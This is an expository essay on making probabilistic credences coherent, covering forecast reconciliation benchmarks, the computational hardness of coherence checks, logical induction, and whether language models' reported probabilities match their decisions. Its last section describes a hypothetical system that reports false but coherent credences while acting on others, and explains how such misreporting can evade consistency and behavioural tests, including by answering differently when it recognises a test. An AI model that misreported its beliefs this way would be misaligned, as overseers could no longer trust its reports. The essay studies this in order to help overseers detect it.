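Neither design always forecasts better. The best evidence comes from hierarchical forecasting, in which regional forecasts must add up to the national one. Networks with built-in coherence have beaten methods that forecast each series separately and then repair the results in several comparisons, though designers of such networks ran most of them. But in a large 2026 test, one of these networks did worse than a crude baseline whose forecasts were repaired afterwards. These are forecasts of quantities, such as sales or tourist numbers, so the results apply only partly to credences.

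The arithmetic of sales forecasts also applies to a language model's credences. Credences in A, B and C winning a contract must add up to the credence that one of them wins, just as regional sales must add up to national sales, and projection can repair both. But a retailer has more information to work with. It records what every product sells each day, so it can measure how wrong each forecast tends to be and train a network on years of data. There is no such record for a language model's credences about one-off events. The retailer also has a complete list of the series and the sums that link them, while nobody has a complete list of the statements a user might ask about.

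### Adding up, least squares and minimum variance

The simplest method, bottom-up forecasting, forecasts only the parts and adds them up. Top-down forecasting forecasts the total and splits it in fixed proportions. Girolimetto, Rombouts and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forecast Reconciliation in R* that both use information from only one level. That can be a serious loss because total sales, for example, are smoother and easier to predict than sales of one product in one shop.

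In reconciliation, forecasters predict the series at every level separately, then adjust all the forecasts until they add up. Suppose the forecasts are 100 for the total and 60 and 50 for its two parts. The parts add up to 110, which is 10 more than the total. Least-squares reconciliation chooses the nearest set of numbers that adds up, which here means changing each forecast by a third of that gap. The total rises to about 103.3, and the parts fall to about 56.7 and 46.7.

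Splitting the gap equally is the best choice if all three forecasts have independent errors of equal variance. Minimum-variance reconciliation, which Wickramasuriya and colleagues introduced in 2019, allows for unequal errors by changing the less reliable forecasts more. If the errors are independent, each forecast changes by a share of the gap proportional to its error variance. For example, if the total's variance is a quarter of each part's, the total changes by one ninth of the gap, or 1.1, and each part by four ninths, or 4.4.

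The table shows the results when the total really is that much more reliable. Expected squared errors are in units of one part's original error variance.

| Forecasts | Total | Parts | Expected squared error, total | Expected squared error, each part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 60 and 50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Least squares | 103.3 | 56.7 and 46.7 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Minimum variance | 101.1 | 55.6 and 45.6 | 0.22 | 0.56 |

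Least squares makes the total less accurate here because it gives too much weight to the unreliable parts. It still lowers the sum of the three errors from 2.25 to 1.5. Minimum variance improves all three forecasts.

For larger hierarchies, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-End Modeling of Hierarchical Time Series*, give the general formula:

$$\tilde y = S\,(S^\top W^{-1} S)^{-1} S^\top W^{-1}\,\hat y$$

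Here $\hat y$ is the list of original forecasts and $\tilde y$ is the reconciled list. The matrix $S$ contains the zeros and ones that add the parts up to every total, and $W$ contains the variances and covariances of the forecast errors. If the errors are assumed to be independent with equal variances, the formula reduces to least squares. The formula gives the smallest error variance only if the original forecasts are unbiased, meaning neither too high nor too low on average. Wang and colleagues say this assumption is normally unrealistic.

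Kim (2026) proves in *Exactness Matters for Physical Rule Enforcement* that if the true values obey the rule, least-squares projection can't increase the total squared error, even when the forecasts are biased. The same geometry lowers the total Brier score of credences. Top-down forecasting has no such guarantee and can spoil forecasts that are already right. If true sales are 100 in total, split 55 and 45, but the historical split is half and half, top-down forecasting changes a perfect forecast to 50 and 50. On five public hierarchies, Kim found that exact reconciliation gave stable results, while moving the forecasts part of the way towards historical proportions helped on some datasets and hurt on others.

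### Putting the repair inside the network

*End-to-End Learning of Coherent Probabilistic Forecasts for Hierarchical Time Series* (Rangapuram, Werner and colleagues, 2021) makes reconciliation part of a neural network. The network predicts a mean and a spread for each series and draws random samples from them. A final layer then projects each sample so that the parts sum to the total. For one total and two parts, this is exactly the least-squares adjustment above, which turns a sample of 100, 60 and 50 into 103.3, 56.7 and 46.7.

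As with other built-in projections, training scores the samples after the projection. An Amazon article, *New take on hierarchical time series forecasting improves accuracy*, argues that reconciling afterwards prevents the levels from learning from each other's data, and that a correction designed for the average case can flatten patterns that are predictable in particular cases.

Olivares, Négiar and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Forecasting with Coherent Aggregation*, suggest that the projection layer could also reduce accuracy, because the network links series only through the projection and doesn't model their correlations directly. Their own network forecasts only the parts, but gives them shared random influences, such as a heatwave that raises ice-cream sales in every region, as well as individual ones. Each sample adds up by construction, and the spread of the total reflects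 how regions tend to rise and fall together. They report an average improvement of 15% over the next best method on six public datasets. Das, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Dirichlet Proportions Model for Hierarchically Coherent Probabilistic Forecasting*, built a top-down network that learns how the split between the parts varies over time. They report improvements of up to 26% on most of their datasets.

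### Head-to-head results

Wang and colleagues compared the Rangapuram network with older methods and a new network of their own. They used the continuous ranked probability score, which grades a whole forecast distribution:

$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}|Y-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|$$

Here $y$ is the outcome, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent draws from the forecast. Lower scores are better, and for a yes/no event the score equals the Brier score. The datasets covered San Francisco road traffic, Australian tourism (a smaller and a larger version), and server traffic at the payment company Alipay. For the statistical methods, the table shows the better of two forecasting models on each dataset.

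| Method | Roads | Tourism | Tourism, large | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical, bottom-up | 0.067 | 0.101 | 0.169 | 0.383 |
| Statistical, least squares | 0.111 | 0.100 | 0.167 | 0.259 |
| Statistical, minimum variance | 0.077 | 0.101 | 0.161 | 0.271 |
| Informer (neural), bottom-up | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.160 | 0.110 |
| DeepVAR (neural), no reconciliation | 0.058 | 0.099 | 0.178 | 0.113 |
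| Rangapuram network | 0.038 | 0.083 | 0.152 | 0.053 |
| Wang network | 0.022 | 0.061 | 0.114 | 0.031 |

The Rangapuram network beat bottom-up, least-squares and minimum-variance forecasts on all four datasets, but not all of its lead comes from built-in coherence. On the server data, replacing the statistical models with Informer, an ordinary neural forecaster, cut the error from 0.259 to 0.110, even though Informer's forecasts were made coherent only by adding up the parts. On the larger tourism dataset, the Rangapuram network was only 5% better than Informer.

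The comparison with DeepVAR is more informative, because the Rangapuram network is a version of DeepVAR with a projection layer. The Rangapuram network's errors were 15% to 53% lower than DeepVAR's, but the two also represented the correlations between series differently, which may account for some of the gap. Wang and colleagues didn't apply least-squares or minimum-variance reconciliation to the finished forecasts of any neural network. Doing so would have shown how much training with the projection improves forecasts beyond applying it afterwards.

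Kim compared the two designs on simulated fluid flow, where fluid can't appear or vanish. The network predicts the flow one step at a time, starting each step from its last prediction. After 100 steps, an ordinary network had an error of 93.9 millionths. Repairing its output reduced the error to 1.13, and building the projection into the forecasting loop reduced it to 0.54. Repair therefore gave nearly all of the improvement, though building the projection in roughly halved the remaining error. Training with a penalty for breaking the rule gave an error of 236, worse than the ordinary network, although results with the penalty varied widely between runs.

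These gains depended on an exact projection, which leaves correct answers unchanged. For flows in pipes and around obstacles, Kim had only approximate corrections. Applying them more strongly could reduce the measured violations but make the forecasts less accurate.

### Coherence without better accuracy on 42,840 series

The largest recent tests use M5, a public record of daily sales at ten Walmart stores in three US states. It has 30,490 series, one for each product in each store, and 42,840 including totals by item, department, store, state and so on. Sprangers, Mergenthaler Canseco and colleagues (2026), in *The Nixtlaverse*, forecast every series for 28 days with exponential smoothing and with LightGBM, then reconciled the results. Exponential smoothing fits a separate model to each series, while LightGBM fits one set of decision trees to all of them.

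Before reconciliation, the forecasts missed the required sums by up to 1,051 units with exponential smoothing and 18,071 with LightGBM. Both repairs eliminated these gaps, and the table shows how they affected accuracy. An error of 1 equals the average past error of a forecast that repeats the sales from a week earlier.

| Forecasts | Smoothing, all series | Smoothing, grand total | LightGBM, all series | LightGBM, grand total | Seconds to reconcile |
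|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.031 | 0.653 | 1.476 | 2.163 | – |
| Bottom-up | 1.029 | 0.677 | 1.653 | 1.723 | 57–60 |
| Minimum variance | 1.033 | 0.672 | 1.321 | 0.605 | 179–197 |

Exponential smoothing's forecasts were nearly unbiased, and repair made almost no difference to them. LightGBM's forecast of the total was badly biased. Adding up its forecasts for the parts improved the total but made the average error worse, and the error for departments rose from 1.149 to 5.694. Minimum-variance repair improved LightGBM's forecasts at every level that Sprangers and colleagues report, even though the formula assumes unbiased forecasts. They work for the company that makes the software, didn't tune the models and ran each repair once, so small differences mean little.

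*End-to-end probabilistic hierarchical forecasting of large hierarchies via probabilistic top-down* (Zambon, Azzimonti and Corani, 2026) tested HINT, a network with built-in coherence, on M5 and on Favorita, a set of about 300,000 series from an Ecuadorian supermarket chain. It compared HINT with repaired forecasts deliberately chosen to need little computation. These repeated the previous week's sales and were then adjusted by least squares, with a different weight for each series. The errors below are for predicted ranges of sales, averaged over the levels of each hierarchy.

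| Method | M5 error | M5 minutes | Favorita error | Favorita minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HINT | 0.283 | 2.0 | 0.277 | 3.8 |
| Last week's sales, weighted least squares | 0.300 | 0.5 | 0.251 | 40.0 |
| Past sales on the same weekday | 0.436 | 1.7 | 0.196 | 10.3 |
| e2eTD | 0.164 | 4.5 | 0.183 | 17.4 |

HINT lost to the repaired forecasts on Favorita and narrowly beat them on M5. Its lead on M5 came entirely from the three most detailed levels. At the nine higher levels, the repaired forecasts were slightly better on average.

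On Favorita, HINT also did worse than a method that involves no learning. This method uses past days with the same weekday as samples of the future, so it is coherent by construction because the sales on any past day add up. The result is surprising because *Probabilistic hierarchical forecasting with deep Poisson mixtures* (2024) reported that a network with the same kind of output improved on earlier methods by 8.1% on Favorita data. The two networks had different architectures, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they show how much a comparison can depend on who sets it up.

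e2eTD, the method Zambon and colleagues developed, forecasts best on both datasets, and it combines the two designs. On M5 it forecasts only 154 totals, reconciles them, and draws samples from the result. It then repeatedly splits each sampled total into smaller groups until it reaches single products, so every sample adds up. If a sampled total is 10, it chooses at random among all the splits from 0 and 10 to 10 and 0, with probabilities based on past sales.

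Zambon and colleagues also ran e2eTD without the reconciliation step. The output was still coherent, because the splitting guarantees that, but the average error was 8.8% higher on M5 and 7.3% higher on Favorita. Reconciliation helped here because it combined information from several levels. For single products in single stores, though, leaving it out raised the error by less than 1%.

### Data, bias and knowing which forecasts err

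Zambon and colleagues suggest that HINT did badly on Favorita because the network had less history to learn from. Favorita had 227 days of training data per series, compared with 1,941 for M5, and it had many more series. A learned repair can fail in the same way. Wang and colleagues tested a method that learns the reconciliation matrix from past errors instead of assuming unbiased forecasts. When paired with one of the statistical models, it scored best among the statistical methods on the road and server data (0.047 and 0.232). On the two tourism datasets it scored 0.589 and 0.564, several times worse than adding up the parts. Both tourism datasets have fewer points in time than series, which is very little data for learning how every forecast should affect every other.

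Bias can do the most damage when a system adds up many small forecasts. In a separate test on M5, Sprangers and colleagues found that the neural forecaster NHITS had the lowest average error on individual products, but its forecasts added up to only 66% to 70% of actual sales. It was trained to minimise absolute error, for which the best forecast is the median. Suppose each of 1,000 products sells one unit on 40% of days. The median for each is zero, so the forecast for the total is also zero. These forecasts are coherent, but actual sales average 400 a day. Honest credences avoid this problem because a probability is an average, but a model that rounded every small probability down to zero would make the same mistake.

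Minimum variance requires estimating which forecasts err most, and *Learning Optimal Projection for Forecast Reconciliation of Hierarchical Time Series* explains that this makes the method hard to use in practice. The full matrix $W$ for M5 would contain about 918 million different variances and covariances, far too many to estimate from 1,941 days. When Sprangers and colleagues tried a version that uses covariances, their computer ran out of memory. The version they completed used only the 42,840 variances, which was enough to correct LightGBM's total.

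Estimated weights aren't always better than equal ones. Wang and colleagues tested both with two statistical models on four datasets, which gives eight comparisons. Minimum variance with an estimated $W$ had lower error in five and least squares in three, including both on the server data, where the estimated weights raised one model's error from 0.265 to 0.347. Someone repairing a language model's credences would usually have even less evidence about which answers to trust, so equal weights are the safer default unless the model has a scored record on similar questions.

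## How much computation does coherence need?

Making a handful of related credences coherent takes almost no computation, but no known method can do it quickly for every large set of linked statements. The difficulty is that the number of possible worlds can double with each new statement. Twenty independent yes/no statements allow about a million worlds, and thirty allow about a billion. Every design faces this problem at some stage, whether in compiling rules, running a program, repairing answers or questioning the model.

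### What the hardness result says

Finger (2019) explains in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* that deciding whether a set of credences is coherent is NP-complete. This means that when a set is coherent, there is a short proof of it that a computer can check quickly. But no known method finds the proof quickly in every case, and a method that did would also quickly solve many other problems that seem equally hard. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

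If $k$ credences are coherent, they fit some probability distribution that uses at most $k+1$ worlds. Listing those worlds with their probabilities gives a short proof of coherence. For thirty statements, 31 of the roughly one billion possible worlds are enough. Anyone can check the list by adding up the probabilities, but finding the right worlds is hard.

If every credence is 1, checking coherence means checking whether all the statements can be true together, which is NP-complete. Uncertainty can make an easy case hard. Suppose every statement has the form "A or B", where either part may be negated. A computer can quickly tell whether all such statements can be true together, but *On the Complexity of the Numerically Definite Syllogistic and Related Fragments* notes that checking credences in them for coherence is still NP-hard. For example, if a model gives 0.9 to each of 1,000 such statements,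 the expected number of true statements is 900. The credences are then coherent only if some possible world makes at least 900 of them true, and finding the largest number that can be true together is also a hard problem.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many practical cases are far easier. If thirty firms bid for a contract and exactly one will win, there are only thirty possible worlds instead of about a billion, and you can check the credences by adding them up. Tests on generated problems suggest that hard cases are uncommon. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) describes an easy-hard-easy pattern, in which the difficult problems cluster around a narrow transition and most others are easy. Nobody has explained this pattern theoretically, and generated problems may not resemble the questions that users ask.

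The result also concerns credences that someone has already stated. A system that answers every question from one stored list of 1,000 worlds is coherent about any statement, like a probabilistic program that reuses the same runs, and it only has to go through the list for each answer. Finding even one world that obeys the rules can be hard if the rules are complicated. But where allowed worlds are easy to find, coherence by itself takes little computation. Making a given set of numbers coherent while changing them as little as possible can take a lot.

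### What each design has to compute

Most of the computation for a constraint layer happens in advance, when software compiles the rules into a circuit. Ahmed and colleagues proved that the layer's running time after that is at most proportional to the size of the rule circuit multiplied by the size of the circuit for the network's distribution. This bound is low only if both circuits are small. They give the size of the rule circuit for the 12 × 12 Warcraft maps as 10¹⁰.

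The computation needed for a Bayesian network, or for a program that defines one, depends on how interconnected its variables are. The usual measure is treewidth, roughly the number of variables a calculation must handle together. In a chain of 100 yes/no facts where each depends only on the one before, the treewidth is 1, and software can work along the chain with tables of four numbers. A treewidth of 29 can require a table of over a billion numbers. According to *Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* (2014), every exact method known at the time took exponentially longer as treewidth grew. A designer can cap the treewidth, and the paper cites evidence that this doesn't greatly limit what a network can express about real data.

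*Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2012) points out that even approximate inference is NP-hard in the worst case, so sampling does not make inference tractable in general.

The computation needed for repair grows with the number of worlds. Andrews notes that the sure-loss program can be solved in time polynomial in the number of worlds and events, but there may be a billion worlds. In the geometric picture, each world is a corner of the coherent set, and the faces between the corners are the inequalities that coherent credences satisfy. Hess and Levine say that the corners are easy to describe but the faces are harder. A short list of faces would make checking easy, because software could test the inequalities one by one. But *A Polynomial-time Fragment of Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation (Technical Report)* (2018) shows that once credences cover combinations of statements,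 no list of manageable length can define exactly the coherent ones, unless NP-complete problems can be solved quickly.

Software can often avoid listing every world by adding worlds only as it needs them. Finger describes a method of this kind, called column generation, which in betting terms works as follows:

1. The software starts with a short list of worlds, one more than the number of credences.
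2. It looks for a distribution over the allowed worlds on the list that fits the credences. If it finds one, the credences are coherent.
3. If it doesn't, the same calculation produces a set of bets that guarantees a profit in every allowed world on the list.
4. A logic solver searches for another allowed world where those bets would earn less. If it finds one, it adds that world to the list and the software returns to step 2. If there is none, the bets are a Dutch book and the credences are incoherent.

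The solver's search is the NP-hard step, so the method can still fail to finish in a reasonable time.

### Extra calls to the model

When a language model supplies the credences, getting them from the model also takes computation. Potash's test of total probability takes $1 + 2K$ calls to the model if the hidden fact has $K$ possible states: one for the probability of the event, $K$ for the probability of each state, and $K$ for the probability of the event in each state. The test takes five calls if the hidden fact is whether a source is careful or careless, and seven if it is which of three possible causes produced a fault. If the hidden fact combines ten yes/no facts, it has 1,024 states, and a single check takes 2,049 calls.

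A tester could save one call by calculating the last state's probability from the others. Potash asked for all of them and tried rescaling them to sum to 1. Rescaling lowered a model's mean residual by at most about a quarter, so most of the incoherence did not come from the probabilities failing to sum to 1.

Repeated repair by negation doubles the number of forecasts with each round. In the first round, ArbitrageForecaster asks the model for two forecasts, one for the question and one for its negation. In the second round, each of those must itself be a repaired forecast, which takes four, so $r$ rounds take $2^r$. This agrees with the appendix by Paleka and colleagues, which gives the number of forecasts in one round as

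$$1 + \sum_i (n_i - 1)$$

where $n_i$ is the number of questions linked by rule $i$. Negation links two questions, so the formula gives 2. Four rounds take 16 forecasts, plus 15 calls to write the negated questions.

Many of these forecasts are repeats. If the system always negates a given sentence the same way, four rounds involve only five different questions: the original, its negation, the negation of that, and so on. Storing the answers would cut the number of forecasts from 16 to five.

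The appendix also seems to overestimate the cost of applying all ten rules repeatedly. By its formula, only 21 of the 49 calls in one round are forecasts, and only the forecasts have to be repaired again. Four rounds would then take about 467,000 calls instead of 5.8 million. If every call costs the same, the estimate would fall from $2,500 per question to about $200, which is still far too much for routine use.

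### Checking small groups

The usual compromise is to check only small groups of statements, such as a question and its negation. This can miss larger contradictions, as with the three bids. In an example from Finger, a doctor believes every patient with a certain disease has at least two of three genes, but in the data each gene is present in 60% of patients.

The doctor's hypothesis requires every patient to have at least two of the three genes, and each gene has a probability of 0.6. The probabilities for any two genes are consistent with this hypothesis. Every patient must have at least one of the two, which is possible if 20% of patients have both, 40% have only the first and 40% have only the second. But the probabilities for all three genes are inconsistent with it, because they imply that the average patient has 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 genes, fewer than the required 2. If a ticket on a gene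 pays 1 when the patient has it, a trader who buys a third of a ticket on each gene pays 0.60 and receives at least 0.67.

Checking only pairs can miss much larger contradictions in larger sets. Suppose 100 firms bid for a contract that exactly one will win, and a model gives every firm a credence of 0.5. The credences add up to 50 instead of 1, but every pair passes because two exclusive outcomes can each have a probability of 0.5. The table shows the effect of checking larger groups. The last column gives the total Brier score after the smallest repair, measured by squared distance, that makes every group of that size pass.

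| Size of group | Number of groups | Highest credence every firm could have | Total Brier score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 0.50 | 25.00 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 0.33 | 11.44 |
| 5 | 75 million | 0.20 | 4.60 |
| 10 | 17 trillion | 0.10 | 1.80 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Checking every group of ten is unnecessary here, since one sum over all 100 firms is enough to find the whole problem. It's better to choose groups by the known rules than by size alone.

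In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy describes levels of partial coherence. At level $k$, a trader can bet on at most $k$ statements at once, in groups linked by known rules. The trader's best guaranteed profit equals the largest violation in any such group. This profit never falls as $k$ rises, and it equals the full sure loss when $k$ covers all the statements. For a fixed $k$, checking time grows only polynomially with the number of statements.

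Dragonevskiy also proves that projecting credences onto any rung lowers their total Brier score in every possible world. The proof is the same as for full projection, because the credences that pass on a given rung form a convex set that contains every world. A designer can therefore stop at whatever rung the available compute allows without making the total worse, as long as the rules are right.

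A bounded system can be coherent on every rung if it answers from a stored list of worlds. Dragonevskiy therefore goes too far in concluding that any bounded agent, human or machine, can be coherent only up to some rung. The conclusion applies better to systems like language models, which produce each answer separately and would have to check the answers against one another to make them coherent.

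### Why mathematical statements are worse

More computing power isn't enough to make credences in mathematical statements coherent. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit might reasonably give this a credence of 10%. But the digit is the same in every logically possible world, so the only coherent credence is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

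The same conclusion follows from the rule that if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, basic arithmetic implies it, so a coherent reasoner has to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. The argument applies to every consequence of what the reasoner believes, however long the proof. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. No computer program can meet it for arithmetic, because no program can decide for every statement whether it is provable. A coherence test that included such statements would therefore penalise a model for reasonable uncertainty.

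In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed relaxing the rule until the reasoner has proved that A implies B. But that doesn't determine what the reasoner should believe before finding a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues address this with logical induction, which requires that a reasoner's contradictions can't be exploited forever.

The reasoner posts a price for each statement every day, while a slow procedure proves theorems one after another. A trader is a program that decides what to buy and sell, using computing time that grows only polynomially with the number of days. It exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.5 forever, a trader can buy one share every day. Once the procedure proves the statement, each share is worth 1, so the trader gains 0.5 a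 day. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no such trader can exploit.

This is weaker than ruling out Dutch books. A logical inductor could give our three bids probabilities that add up to 1.2 today, as long as no trader can keep profiting from such mistakes without limit.

Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to build a logical inductor. Each day, their algorithm combines the orders of a growing list of traders, limiting each trader's budget and giving less weight to those further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the combined orders can gain almost nothing. Such prices always exist because the traders' orders have to change smoothly as prices change.

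The prices provably settle into a coherent distribution eventually. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) explains that this isn't enough by itself, because a reasoner could give a theorem any probability until it finds a proof, then switch to 1, and still be coherent in the limit.

A logical inductor has to do better than this, because it also learns patterns before it can prove them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer to run on larger inputs, and there is no general proof that it never outputs anything else. For large enough $n$, the inductor will be nearly certain by day $n$ that the output for input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2, even if running the program would take far longer. If late digits of π are hard to predict, it learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%.

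Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate, for every provable statement, a day after which the probability their algorithm assigns to it will stay close to 1. Such a program could be used to decide whether a statement is provable, because a probability that was still low after that day would show that the statement had no proof. They describe their algorithm as "ultimately impractical".

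Dragonevskiy's ladder also weakens the trader, but it limits how many statements the trader can bet on at once instead of how long it can compute. An overseer can check the guarantee on today's answers, though it covers only groups of statements within that limit.

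## Do coherent reports show what a model believes?

A system with enough computing power could pass every coherence check without reporting what it believes. It could answer all questions from one joint distribution and base its decisions on another. An overseer can look for this by comparing the system's reports with its decisions, though some misreporting still goes undetected.

### True, coherent and faithful reports

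An overseer may want a reported credence to be accurate, coherent with the system's other reports, and faithful, meaning that the system acts on it. A report can have one of these properties without the others. If someone greatly overestimates the risk of flying, reports that estimate and takes the train because of it, the report is faithful and may be coherent with their other reports, but it is inaccurate.

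Suppose a system monitors the pumps in a factory and orders replacements. It acts on a credence of 0.40 that a bearing in one pump is worn. But when the operator asks about that pump, the system answers from a second distribution, which gives a worn bearing a probability of only 0.10.

| Statement | Credence it acts on | Credence it reports |
|---|---|---|
| The bearing is worn | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| The bearing is not worn | 0.60 | 0.90 |
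| The pump will leak this month, if the bearing is worn | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The pump will leak this month, if it is not worn | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The pump will leak this month | 0.23 | 0.095 |

The reported credences pass every check. The first two add up to 1, and the two ways of getting the chance of a leak agree, because 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.095. No trader can guarantee a profit by betting at these odds. Asking more questions won't help the operator either, as long as the system answers them all from the second distribution.

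A system with an explicit joint distribution can easily produce a false but coherent one. For example, it can divide the probability of every world with a worn bearing by six, then rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. A language model that works out each answer separately may be less able to keep false answers consistent, as people sometimes are under cross-examination. But current models also contradict themselves when they have no reason to mislead anyone, so the operator couldn't tell from a contradiction whether the model was lying or had made a mistake.

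Outcomes could eventually show that the pump system's reports differ from the credences it acts on. If those credences are calibrated, about 40% of the bearings it reports at 0.10 will turn out to be worn. Detecting this takes many pumps, and the method doesn't help with one-off events.

The nearest real case is role-play. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to play historical characters such as Darwin, then used probes to test whether its internal activity represented the characters' false beliefs as true. On a scale where 0 is a typical false statement and 1 a typical true one, ordinary training on in-character answers raised the score of these beliefs by only 0.05. But that model's answers were also inconsistent. It stood by a false belief only 14% of the time when challenged, and reasoned from it in 34% of follow-up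 questions.

A more thorough method of character training made the model far more consistent in its role, raising those figures to 62% and 70%, but the probe score rose by only 0.12. Sturgeon and colleagues tested plain assertions, not probabilities, and they acknowledge that the probes may measure something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

### Does a language model have credences at all?

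A model can report its credences faithfully only if it has them. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that carrying information isn't enough for belief. Tracks in the snow carry information about local wildlife, but the snow doesn't believe anything. A false belief is also defective simply because it is false, whereas nothing is wrong with imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't.

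Hofweber and colleagues argue that, by this standard, a model that has only learned to predict text has no beliefs. The function of its internal states is to help it predict the text, even when the text is false. The model doesn't have to be coherent either, because the text it predicts contradicts itself. Further training that rewards truthful answers can change this by giving the internal states the function of being true. Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters can only reward what they believe to be true, so the link to truth may be weaker than the argument needs.

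If a model has beliefs, we still need a way to measure their strength. Hofweber and colleagues propose asking "Is it the case that $p$?" and looking at the probabilities the model gives to its possible replies:

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Here $as(p)$ is the total probability of all replies that agree, such as "yes" and "sure", and $ds(p)$ is the total for all those that disagree. Other replies don't count. If a model gives 0.30 to agreeing, 0.10 to disagreeing and 0.60 to replies such as "As an AI language model, I can't say", its credence is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. In practice, using only "yes" and "no" may be a good enough approximation.

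These are still probabilities of words. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) points out that a further mapping is needed to get from probabilities of token sequences to probabilities about the world. Different mappings can give conflicting results. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Qwen's first word was often "no" for both a statement and its negation, while its written probabilities leaned the other way. The proposal would treat the first-word readings as Qwen's credences, which would make those credences badly incoherent, but it's just as plausible that Qwen tended to start its answers with "no".

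A more basic problem for an overseer is that the proposal can't detect misreporting, because it defines a credence by what the model is inclined to say. If the pump system had learned to answer "no" whenever someone asked about worn bearings, it would by definition have a low credence that the bearings were worn, even while it ordered new pumps.

Another approach starts from behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman on interpretationism, the view that a system has particular beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. This view can be useful even if you don't accept it as a definition of belief, since an overseer mostly wants to know what the system will do.

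### Comparing reports with decisions

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the probabilities a model reports could be the beliefs behind its decisions. They gave each of four models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability that each patient had a disease. In a separate conversation, they gave the model the same description and asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or decline to decide. Each of the four tasks had 200 patients. Two tasks used real records on heart disease and diabetes, and two used Bayesian networks that a paediatrician had built for babies and children with fever or persistent crying.

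Faithful reports should meet two conditions:

- **Sufficiency.** Once we know the reported probability, the model's decision should tell us nothing more about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model reports 30% for a hundred patients but diagnoses the disease in twenty of them, and those twenty turn out to be ill more often than the rest. The model had information that it used in the decision but left out of the report.
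- **Monotonicity.** As the reported probability rises, the model's choices should shift towards options that are worth more if the patient is ill. This is needed because a system that reported random numbers and also acted at random would satisfy sufficiency.

Both conditions can be tested without knowing the model's preferences, such as how much weight it gives to a missed diagnosis. Yamin and colleagues prove that the conditions both hold if and only if some roughly rational decision-maker with the reported beliefs would behave the same way as the model.

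All 16 combinations of model and task failed on sufficiency, though often not by much. Using the model's decision along with its reported probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 5% to 6% for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Monotonicity clearly held in nine combinations and clearly failed in one, Llama on fever. The other six were compatible with choices that didn't change with the reported probability over part of its range.

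The same study also used the law of total probability to check coherence. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on the coherence check. Yamin and colleagues had not expected the two results to match, because someone can sincerely hold, and act on, conflicting beliefs.

They also warn that passing both conditions wouldn't rule out deliberate misreporting. Suppose the pump system replaces a pump whenever the credence it acts on exceeds 0.30, but always reports a sixth of the odds it acts on. Sufficiency holds because its reports contain all the information it uses, on a different scale. Monotonicity holds because higher reports go with more replacements. A credence of 0.30 becomes a report of about 0.07. To a tester who doesn't know its preferences, the system looks honest but very cautious, replacing any pump with more than a 7% chance of a worn bearing.

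The operator could catch this by telling the system when to act. If the system is told to replace pumps only above 30%, it breaks that instruction when it replaces one it reported at 10%. Smolin and Wilder's experiments included instructions of this kind. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a hidden-role party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Three questions asked how likely something was, and thirteen asked for a decision. Most of the decision questions came in equivalent versions. For example, a model should act above a 20% probability if it is given that threshold, if a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or if a bet on the event wins four points when the event happens and loses one when it doesn't.

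Smolin and Wilder assumed that a model's 16 answers about each case all depended on one hidden number, its degree of belief, and used some of the answers to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. The strongest model examined in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra, also acted close to the thresholds it was given. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the same decision was framed as a bet.

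This is the best evidence so far that a capable model's stated probabilities are related to its choices. But it covers only simple decisions about hypothetical cases, and a system would still pass if it stuck to the same false probabilities whenever it recognised a test.

Smolin and Wilder also found that a belief can belong to one conversation more than to the model as a whole. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Two contradictory answers from separate conversations may therefore each be faithful to what the model would do in that conversation.

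### Looking for credences inside the network

If reports can mislead, one could try to read credences directly from a network's internal activity. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, which does this without any labelled facts. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025), a later development of the method, gives the example of "Cats are mammals. Yes." and "Cats are mammals. No." A probe reads the network's activity for each version and outputs probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$. Training minimises the average of

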